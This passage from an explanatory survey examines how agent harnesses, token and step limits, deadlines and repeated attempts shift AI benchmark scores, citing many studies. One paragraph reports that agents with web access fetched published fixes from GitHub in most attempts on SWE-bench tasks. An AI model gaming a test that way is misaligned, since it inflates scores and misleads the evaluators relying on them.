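Both models use the same harness within each column, yet GPT-4o leads by 41 points in the first and trails by 27 in the second. After reading some of the runs, the researchers think GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its commands or broke the format that UniACE required. The first column uses the benchmark's previously reported scores, so the columns may differ in more than the harness. If each model were scored on its better result, GPT-4o would lead by 61.2% to 55.7%.

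GPT-4o did badly in the shared harness and much better in the original one. This weakens one of the arguments in Zhu's earlier paper, that a controlled test is like a written exam and a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. The later paper more cautiously presents the shared harness as an explicit test condition whose effects remain in the scores.

### What a ranking under one condition supports

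Even if one model beats another by more than the variation between reruns, the ranking and the size of the lead hold only for the conditions of that test. In UniACE's harness, Gemini-2.5-Flash led Qwen3-30B-A3B on web-search tasks by 46.5 points when both searched the live web, and by 19.5 when both used saved copies of pages. The saved pages came from the benchmark's own list of sources, so the agents also had less irrelevant material to sort through.

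A ranking by pass rate also doesn't show which model is cheaper to use. On a set of shopping tasks in UniACE, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B scored within two points of each other, but Llama used about 15 times as many input tokens. Cost also depends on the harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the number of tokens an agent used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40 between harnesses.

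An evaluator can repeat the comparison in several harnesses, chosen beforehand, to test whether the ranking holds in more than one. If model A leads in all of them, a buyer whose own harness resembles one of them has some reason to rely on the ranking. If the order changes, the buyer needs the result for the harness most like their own, because an average across the set could favour the model that does worse in that harness.

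## Does the harness matter as much as the model?

When two models swap ranks from one harness to another, neither ranking is the true one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues would score a model only in combination with its harness. Their stronger claim, the *Binding Constraint Thesis*, is that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the choice of harness often changes the score at least as much as the choice of model.

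Their reasoning comes from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. The harness determines how soon the model is told about a failed command, how much of the original task stays in view, and whether the agent can return to an earlier state. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but on this account recovery from a mistake depends on the harness and doesn't improve with the model. That seems too strong, because a model that reads a failed test and rewrites its patch is doing much of the recovery itself, and the harness only has to pass on the test result. Experiments are needed to measure how much more a harness contributes.

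### Splitting the variance

The experiment needs a grid, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. The variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the overall mean) then splits exactly into three parts:

total variance = model + harness + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' averages across harnesses. The harness part is the variance of the harnesses' averages across models. The interaction is what remains after both sets of averages have done their work. An invented example with two models and two harnesses shows how it can dominate:

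| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Average | 56 | 54 | 55 |

Both models average 55, so the model part is 0. Each harness average is 1 point from the overall mean, so the harness part is 1² = 1. Based on these averages alone, both models would score 56 in the first harness and 54 in the second. Every actual score is 4 points away from its prediction, so the interaction is 4² = 16. The models differ by 8 points in each harness, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancel out in their averages.

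Chance affects all three parts. If reruns vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and each pairing runs once, noise adds 1 to each part on average. The harness part in the example could therefore be entirely noise, but an interaction of 16 is much harder to explain that way.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues say a grid of comparable models on long tasks would refute their claim if changing the model, with the harness fixed, produced more variance on average than changing the harness with the model fixed. In the example, those figures are 16 and 17. Subtracting the interaction, which both figures include, leaves 0 for the model and 1 for the harness. The test therefore depends on whether average scores differ more between models or between harnesses, and whoever runs the experiment chooses both the models and the harnesses.

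The restriction to comparable models stops a critic from refuting the thesis by adding an obviously weak model to the grid. It also guarantees, before any task is run, that the model's contribution to score differences will be small. The researchers admit that "comparable" has no formal definition yet, and that the leaderboards they would use to judge comparability already mix the effects of model and harness. Still, the top few entries on a leaderboard usually have similar scores, and those are the entries people most want to rank.

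### Evidence for large harness effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models that scored within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard and built three harnesses. They ran each model with each harness twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness didn't retry failed tool calls, compress old text or check the output. The improved one added retries, compression and clearer error messages, and the full one also checked each step and could roll back to an earlier state.

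| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

By the formula above, the model part is 0.6, the harness part 16.7 and the interaction 1.8. The researchers also counted six reversals of order among nine possible comparisons, though three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in 200 attempts. The harness effect is clear, but the researchers designed the harnesses to range from bare to elaborate, so the grid measures what good engineering adds to a poor harness. The gap between two finished products could be much smaller.

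*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is arguably a fairer test, because Starace published his predictions before collecting the data. He ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, which require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The questions covered two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question. One harness was the plain ReAct loop. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a plan, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

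The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude attempts that crashed because Anthropic's interface returned an error code the software could not read. If the crashes are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. Counting them penalizes harnesses for errors unrelated to their design, but if the crashes fell mostly on hard questions, excluding them inflates the scores of the harnesses that crashed more.

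The 28 points are also hard to read as the value of a planner and a rater because the harnesses differed in their tools as well as the loop. ReAct kept its standard tools, including a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two had almost the same estimated effect on Opus, which is consistent with the suspicion that the tools may explain part of the difference.

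The evidence that the harness's effect depends on the model is stronger. Starace fitted a statistical model with and without this interaction, and the version without it fitted much worse whether or not he counted the crashes. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and only 6 for GPT-5.5. Even those 6 points may overstate the harness's effect, because noise alone can produce a gap between the highest and lowest of three scores.

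Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran a broader study with less control over the harnesses. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Most benchmarks came with a specialist harness. On three of them, the team also tried a generalist harness, which had the same set-up for every benchmark. The specialist harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. The team also compared two harnesses for web browsing. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

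Agents lost some points for reasons that had little to do with skill. One benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and set a flag. Some models wrote a sentence explaining that they had found nothing, and the grader marked it wrong.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite the leaderboard's largest gaps, all on the small version of SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the specialist harness to the generalist one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. For o4-mini the drop was nearly 48 points. But Sonnet leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both harnesses. For these two models, the harness part of the variance is 289, the model part 121 and the interaction 0. A large harness effect alone doesn't make a leaderboard's order wrong, because a harness can sharply lower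 every model's score and still rank two models correctly.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. They warn that their results depend heavily on using the generalist harness as the baseline. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same when the harness changed, but on most of the other benchmarks it changed substantially.

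### Swapping the harness and running it again

None of this shows how much the scores would have varied if the evaluators had changed nothing. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses that variation as its baseline. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses that people use for daily work. Claude Code and OpenCode have file-editing tools, long instructions and automatic compaction, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command line and no help with a long history. They also reran every model, five of the seven in all three harnesses.

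The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, and four also attempted 447 others. The agents worked offline because, in earlier runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

Liu and Han counted *flips*, tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for both a rerun and a change of harness. Changing the model flipped 26%. The files that the agents edited also overlapped about as much after a change of harness as after a rerun, and less after a change of model.

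Scores can differ even when flip rates are equal. A flip rate of 13% on 45 tasks means that about six tasks flip. The score doesn't change if three flip each way, but it moves by 13 points if all six flip the same way. Liu and Han therefore also checked whether a harness kept winning the same tasks. For the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results on a task in both rounds of runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of those cases. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases.

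The larger set of tasks made it possible to put limits on how much the harnesses differed. Comparing three pairs of harnesses on each of four models gave twelve comparisons, and in eight of them the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, and the interval excluded a difference of more than 2 points. The simplest of the three harnesses therefore performed about as well as one of the most elaborate, which is some evidence against the view that reliability comes from a harness's added features.

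A single run can suggest a difference between harnesses that repeat runs don't support. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. When both runs were combined, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

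Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Much of this gap probably arises because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, and OpenCode doesn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended on a reply that hit the limit, and 33 of them failed. On the tasks where this had happened, OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts with a higher limit. That increase is consistent with the explanation but isn't statistically significant.

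With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, by contrast, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. That was the largest of 21 differences on a small set, so chance probably exaggerated it. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A buyer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would be wrong about how it performs with the other.

Liu and Han report that they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks, and a 5-point difference four times in five with 445 scored tasks. So the tie on the hardest tasks doesn't show that the harnesses are equal there, and the study could have missed a 3-point advantage on a single model in either set.

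On *Agents' Last Exam*, a 2026 benchmark, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Most of those scores came from single runs. The comparison also slightly exaggerates how much the model matters, because the range of twelve numbers tends to be wider than the range of five. If both groups followed a bell curve, the difference in group size alone would make the models' range about 1.4 times as wide. After adjusting for this, the models' scores are roughly two and a half times as spread out as the harnesses' scores.

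### Why the studies disagree

The same split of variance applies to any complete grid. A third grid comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, who crossed four models with four harnesses, ran each task four times, and collected 52,168 runs over six benchmarks. Working from the published scores on repository repair tasks, and averaging reruns, the three grids divide up like this:

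| Study | Tasks | Range of model averages | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 100 | 57% to 59% | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Liu and Han | 447 | 69% to 94% | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| *When Agents Fail* | 45 | 22% to 44% | 34% | 34% | 32% |

The shares include some noise, and one of Liu and Han's models completed only 391 of the tasks in every harness. But all three studies used tasks from SWE-bench, and noise is far too small to explain the gap between 3% and 94%.

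The first two rows differ mostly because of which models and harnesses each study compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose almost tied models and deliberately unequal harnesses. Liu and Han chose finished harnesses and models that ranged from a small open one to Claude Opus 5.5. If Liu and Han had kept only their two middle models, the model's share would have fallen from 94% to 59%. If Zhang, Xu and colleagues had left out their minimal harness, the harness part would have fallen from 16.7 to 6.7. Neither study is wrong, but Liu and Han's models are too unequal for their result to refute the thesis on its own terms. Nobody has a principled way to draw a representative sample of harnesses, so any figure for how much the harness matters applies only to the particular models and harnesses compared.

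All four harnesses in the third row were real products, so a deliberately weak harness can't explain the results. MiniMax M3 solved 63% of the tasks in OpenCode and 31% in Codex CLI. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview stayed between 31% and 36% in all four harnesses, so it beat MiniMax in Codex CLI but lost to it badly in OpenCode. This is the same pattern as in the invented example, but on a larger scale and with each score based on four runs.

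Some of these gaps come from runs that left nothing to grade. *When Agents Fail* reports how often an agent finished normally and left a result the grader could use, whether or not it was correct. On the 45 repair tasks, Kimi K2.7's rate in Codex CLI was about 18 percentage points lower than the model's and harness's averages would predict. It solved 11% of the tasks in Codex CLI and 49% in OpenCode.

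However, a model can finish a run cleanly and still leave much of the work undone. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks that run over several simulated days, Kimi finished cleanly every time in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100, compared with 70 in OpenCode. The researchers found that in 7% of the attempts in Codex CLI, and 41% in Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored 12, the model's reasoning included a next action that the model never issued. But within each harness, those attempts scored only slightly lower than the others, so the missing actions can't explain the 58-point gap, whose cause is still unknown.

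Failures like these make it hard to say where the harness ends. Before a benchmark can test a harness, someone has to write an adapter, the code that connects the two. Liu and Han cite a case from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark for comparing harnesses, in which the same model and harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is about twice the 27.4-point spread that *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports among five harnesses on the same benchmark. The spread for the choice of model was 29.4 points. If an evaluator writes a more thorough adapter for one harness than for another, the difference in their scores may mostly reflect the adapters.

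Liu and Han repaired their harnesses where they could. OpenCode normally downloads a search program the first time it needs one, which fails offline, so they installed it in advance. Repairs like this narrow the differences between harnesses. They are appropriate for comparing designs, but not for predicting how a product will perform for a customer who installs it unmodified on a machine without internet access.

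The harness's effect also depends on the kind of task. *When Agents Fail* compares the same models and harnesses across different tasks. On VitaBench, where the agent handles customer services such as bookings, MiniMax scored between 45% and 51% with every harness. On LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over very long contexts, it scored from 13% in Pi CLI to 87% in Codex CLI, and Codex CLI was the best harness for all four models. Liu and Han's two extra benchmarks, spreadsheet editing and data analysis, showed no consistent difference between harnesses, but they tried only one model on them. Harnesses plausibly differ more on long contexts because memory management matters most there.

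Scores also vary between identical runs of the same model and harness. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of model and harness 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their measure of accuracy, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out much of this variation, so the result matters mainly to teams that test agents on a single task of their own.

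In the grid of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the two runs of each pairing never differed by more than one point. At the flip rates that Liu and Han measured, two runs over 100 tasks would typically differ by 2 or 3 points, so a difference of one point or less in all nine pairings would be very unlikely. The two runs probably understate the noise, but not by enough to explain the gains of 8 to 13 points from the minimal harness to the full one.

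Step limits may explain some of those gains. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped every agent after 50 steps, and their logs show that agents in the minimal harness often reached a plausible repair and then ran out of steps. Liu and Han allowed 300. A harness that wastes steps is a serious handicap when an agent has only 50, but may just make runs more expensive when it has 300.

### What the harness does to the bill

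Evidence that harnesses change costs is more consistent than evidence that they change pass rates, but the size of the effect on costs again depends on the model. Liu and Han found that, on the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code.

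The cost depends on how many tokens the harness sends at each step and how many steps it takes. At every step, a harness resends its instructions and tool descriptions, which come to about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. It also resends whatever history it has kept. The harness with the shortest instructions and tool descriptions can therefore use the most tokens overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and resent a longer history each time.

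Prices complicate this further because companies charge less for input they have recently processed and cached. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 through a harness called pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because far less of Claude Code's input came from the cache. A different host could narrow that gap without changing either harness. The 40-fold gap in tokens in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* may not be exact, because its harnesses did not all report tokens in the same way. The harnesses that used the most and fewest tokens took similar numbers of turns and solved similar numbers of tasks.

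### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Starace predicted that the choice of harness would matter less as models got stronger, and the results on the easier GAIA questions support this. With crashed attempts excluded, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Epoch's finding that harnesses matter most for weaker models fits the results on the easier questions but not the harder ones.

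Part of the explanation may be that a score near 100% has little room to rise. Suppose a better harness multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. A model that solved half the tasks would rise by 23 points, to 73%, while a model that solved 95% would rise by only 3. The strong model therefore looks insensitive to the harness on easy tasks, even though its odds changed by the same factor. On harder tasks, its score would change more.

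Other studies found no steady decline. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on office work in several languages, scored from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score of all but was also the most sensitive to the harness, scoring 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex. GLM-5.1 stayed between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four. Each figure is the best of three runs, which makes small differences unreliable but is unlikely to explain Opus 4.8's gap of 0.225. In Liu and Han's tests, however, Opus 5.5 was among the steadiest models, passing 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every harness.

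Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, varied only the amount of structure in the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96% of 24 small tasks with two lines of instructions but 58% with a four-step procedure, because it began to explain its work where the task required a strict data format. Gemma4:e2B, a far smaller model, passed 92% with every version of the instructions. Cho ran each combination only once, so small differences are unreliable, but the large ones don't follow the models' size or general strength.

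How a model was trained may affect its dependence on a harness more than how strong it is. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a company can train its models inside its own harness and adjust the two together, which would fit Opus 4.8's result in Claude Code. But models don't always do best in their own company's harness. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the same office tasks in Hermes, another company's harness, than in OpenAI's Codex. Liu and Han cite more direct evidence that training matters. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another, while the versions without that training varied far less. If developers increasingly train their models this way, stronger models could become more dependent on their harnesses.

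## How limits on tokens and time change results

Some of the disagreement about harnesses may come from the studies' different step limits. Evaluators have to set some limit, because a stuck agent could otherwise run indefinitely. The limit doesn't affect tasks that the agent finishes early, but it turns a pass into a failure when the agent needs slightly more steps than the limit allows.

A tight token limit can make a capable agent fail almost every run. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with a cap of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs, because it kept using up the budget before it had written anything. When the researchers doubled the cap, it passed 32 of 62. It also passed all four runs in a small control batch where they enforced the larger cap but left the old figure in the task text, so the improvement came from the enforced cap rather than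 the stated one.

Capping only private reasoning can have a similar effect. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of agents on a bomb-defusal game. Teams running on Qwen-3.8-Flash won 20% of games with reasoning switched off, 31% with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens, and 60% with no cap.

### Why the longest tasks fail first

For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task with the time the task takes a skilled person. Tokens rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around that trend. Wasteful agents are unlikely to explain the trend, because AISI counted only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task.

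Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a person, and the evaluator stops it at 2.5 million. It will pass tasks of up to two and a half hours and fail all the longer ones, even if it could have finished them with more tokens. AISI saw something like this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

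*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats a run that reaches its limit as a *censored* observation, meaning the evaluator knows that the agent needed more than the limit allowed, but not how much more. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. Some of the stopped agents would have succeeded soon afterwards, and others would never have finished.

To judge which is more likely, an evaluator can plot the share of runs that have succeeded by each token count. If the curve is still rising at the cap, more tokens would probably have produced more passes, so the score is a lower bound. If the curve has been flat for a long stretch, more tokens alone probably wouldn't have helped.

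### Where larger budgets helped

AISI staff and academic colleagues ran the broadest test of this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same simple ReAct harness, with compaction once the context passed 130,000 tokens. Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved.

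The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. To prevent endless loops, a second model ended the attempt when it judged that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

The five main benchmarks covered command-line work, software repair, research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The table shows how much the average score rose when the token budget grew from the largest in common use to the study's cap. The last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

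| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench (hard set) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

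McFadyen and colleagues conclude that budgets above the usual ones would add little to scores on the two software benchmarks. That seems too pessimistic for Terminal-Bench, because they raised its budget by only 37%. Relative to the increase in budget, its scores rose almost as fast as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. But a rate measured over such a small increase is imprecise, and FrontierMath's rate is based on only twelve problems.

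The researchers also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. On the first, a set of 71 tasks where the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the second, The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the higher cap of 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of it.

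On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. But almost no attempts came near the cap of 10 million, because nearly all ended when the model began repeating itself. The models ran out of different answers, so the result doesn't show what they could do with 10 million tokens of useful work. They also had no tools on this benchmark. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

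Readers often can't tell where on such a curve a published score lies. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources for these benchmarks didn't state a token limit and 47 didn't state a time limit.

### Second tries and feedback

Allowing further submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by amounts ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

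Such feedback is realistic for some tasks but not others. A coding agent can run the test suite and find out that its fix failed. On an exam question, the model can only be told it is wrong by someone who already has the answer, and that person would have no reason to use the agent.

The study also scored attempts generously, counting one as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The curves could therefore never fall. In the attempts without feedback, counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. HealthBench scores fell the most because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the scores didn't change.

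### Why the budget changes the apparent speed of progress

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every 4.8 months at the smaller budget, for example, it would double every 3 months at the larger one. Over a year, it would grow nearly sixfold at the smaller budget and sixteenfold at the larger.

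A larger token budget makes the trend line steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If it multiplied every model's horizon by the same amount, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. For example, an older model might fail at anything longer than an hour, however many tokens it has, while a newer one can do eight hours of work at a million tokens an hour. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the horizon appears to have grown from 1 hour to 2.5, but with a cap of 50 million, it has grown from 1 hour to 8.

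McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of six benchmarks. According to AISI, newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, put the longest task in the set at 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. In May, AISI said that without the smaller cap, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. Its July estimates come from a penalised fit, a statistical method that gives a finite answer even when a model solves nearly every task, but the answer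 then depends partly on the penalty.

AISI used the small cap to keep scores below the ceiling and to make models from different years comparable. At that cap, it estimated in February 2026 that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview still reached the ceiling, completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

### One long attempt or many short ones

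An agent can spend a large budget on one long attempt or on many short ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The same 50 million tokens would pay for 25 attempts of 2 million each. If these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

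The calculation that strongly favors the short attempts over the single long one assumes that every attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the 5% is an average across a benchmark of 100 tasks, the agent might always solve 5 of them and never solve the other 95, so 25 attempts at each task would still solve only 5%.

Someone also has to find the successful attempt, since picking one of the 25 at random brings the chance of success back to 5%. Even with a checker that accepts every right answer and only 5% of wrong ones, nearly half of the accepted answers would be wrong, because 25 attempts would produce on average 1.25 right answers and about 1.2 wrong ones that the checker accepts.

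In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on which of several attempts is submitted. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems, and in 457 of the 500 cases at least one program was correct. When each model judged its own three programs, it submitted a correct one in only 376 cases, fewer than the 419 that the models solved with a single attempt. In many of the cases where a model missed a correct program, it had returned no usable choice. Submitting the first program whenever that happened would have raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most of the problem's published examples gave 453 and cost less than using the model as a judge.

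McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones by splitting each benchmark's cap among ten attempts. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which assumes a perfect checker. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, probably because those tasks need long stretches of connected work. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

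The total token budget can also change which method works better. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared separate attempts with a loop in which the agent used feedback to improve its code. On 15 hard coding tasks with a budget of 1,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 80% with separate attempts and 58% with the loop. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78% with separate attempts and 93% with the loop.

Outside a test, repeating an attempt may not be possible. An evaluator can reset the computer between attempts, but 24 unwanted airline bookings would remain. For tasks in everyday apps, Yang and colleagues therefore had models draft several plans and carry out only one. This lowered the average score by 4 to 5 points, but mostly because some models failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the result is little evidence of whether comparing plans helps.

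### Deadlines

Whether a model meets a limit on clock time depends on the speed of the server as well as the work required. Such a limit can also cut off the most valuable answers. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulated an automated laboratory where Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject samples. If its answer came late, the laboratory rejected the sample. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned essentially nothing.

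With 60 seconds per decision, reasoning before answering earned 0.123 points more on average than answering at once. With 2.1 seconds, the advantage was 0.005. The researchers then collected answers to 1,200 new decisions and checked which would have met the shorter deadline:

| Answers with reasoning switched on | Share | Average gain over rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2.1 seconds | 45% | 0.051 |
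| Later | 55% | 0.251 |
| All | 100% | 0.161 |

The laboratory would get about 0.023 points per decision, because 45% of answers arrived on time and those answers averaged 0.051. An evaluator who measured quality and speed separately would multiply the overall average of 0.161 by 0.45 and expect about 0.073, more than three times as much. The model could decide how much to reason, and 96% of the answers that arrived on time involved no reasoning. Part of the gap comes from differences between types of decision. When the researchers compared similar decisions, the predicted value was about twice the actual value.

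Deadlines also changed which model was best. On a separate set of decisions, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were worth an average of 0.454 points with no deadline, but 0.047 with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering without reasoning, averaged 0.284 points under the same deadline, the highest of any model tested.

A busy server can have the same effect as a shorter deadline. In one experiment with a small model on one graphics processor, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 tripled total output but reduced the share of reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds from 79% to 1%.

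These were single decisions about imaginary samples, not long agent tasks. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more than on-time ones, about three times as much. But the repeat did not confirm the original finding that answering immediately beats reasoning at 2.1 seconds.

### Are large budgets realistic?

The philosopher Toby Ord warns that time horizons may be growing partly because developers spend more and more on each task. The trend would then show "the Formula 1 of AI performance", or what is possible rather than what is practical. He suggests tracking what an agent's work costs for each hour the task would take a human. AISI's larger budget allows 20 times as many tokens for a horizon 7 times as long, so an agent that used its whole budget on a task at its horizon would cost nearly three times as much per hour of human work.

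At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. That would not deter someone who wanted to break into a company's network and would otherwise need an expert for 20 hours. Evaluators pay more because they need many tasks and repeated attempts. At $10 per attempt, running 100 tasks five times each would cost $5,000 per model.

AISI's partner Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposes judging budgets by *cost per success*:

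cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

The energy used per solved task is high when the token budget is very small, because hardly any attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. In the power electronics study, doubling the budget cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen, so the original budget was far too low even if the only aim was to save energy.

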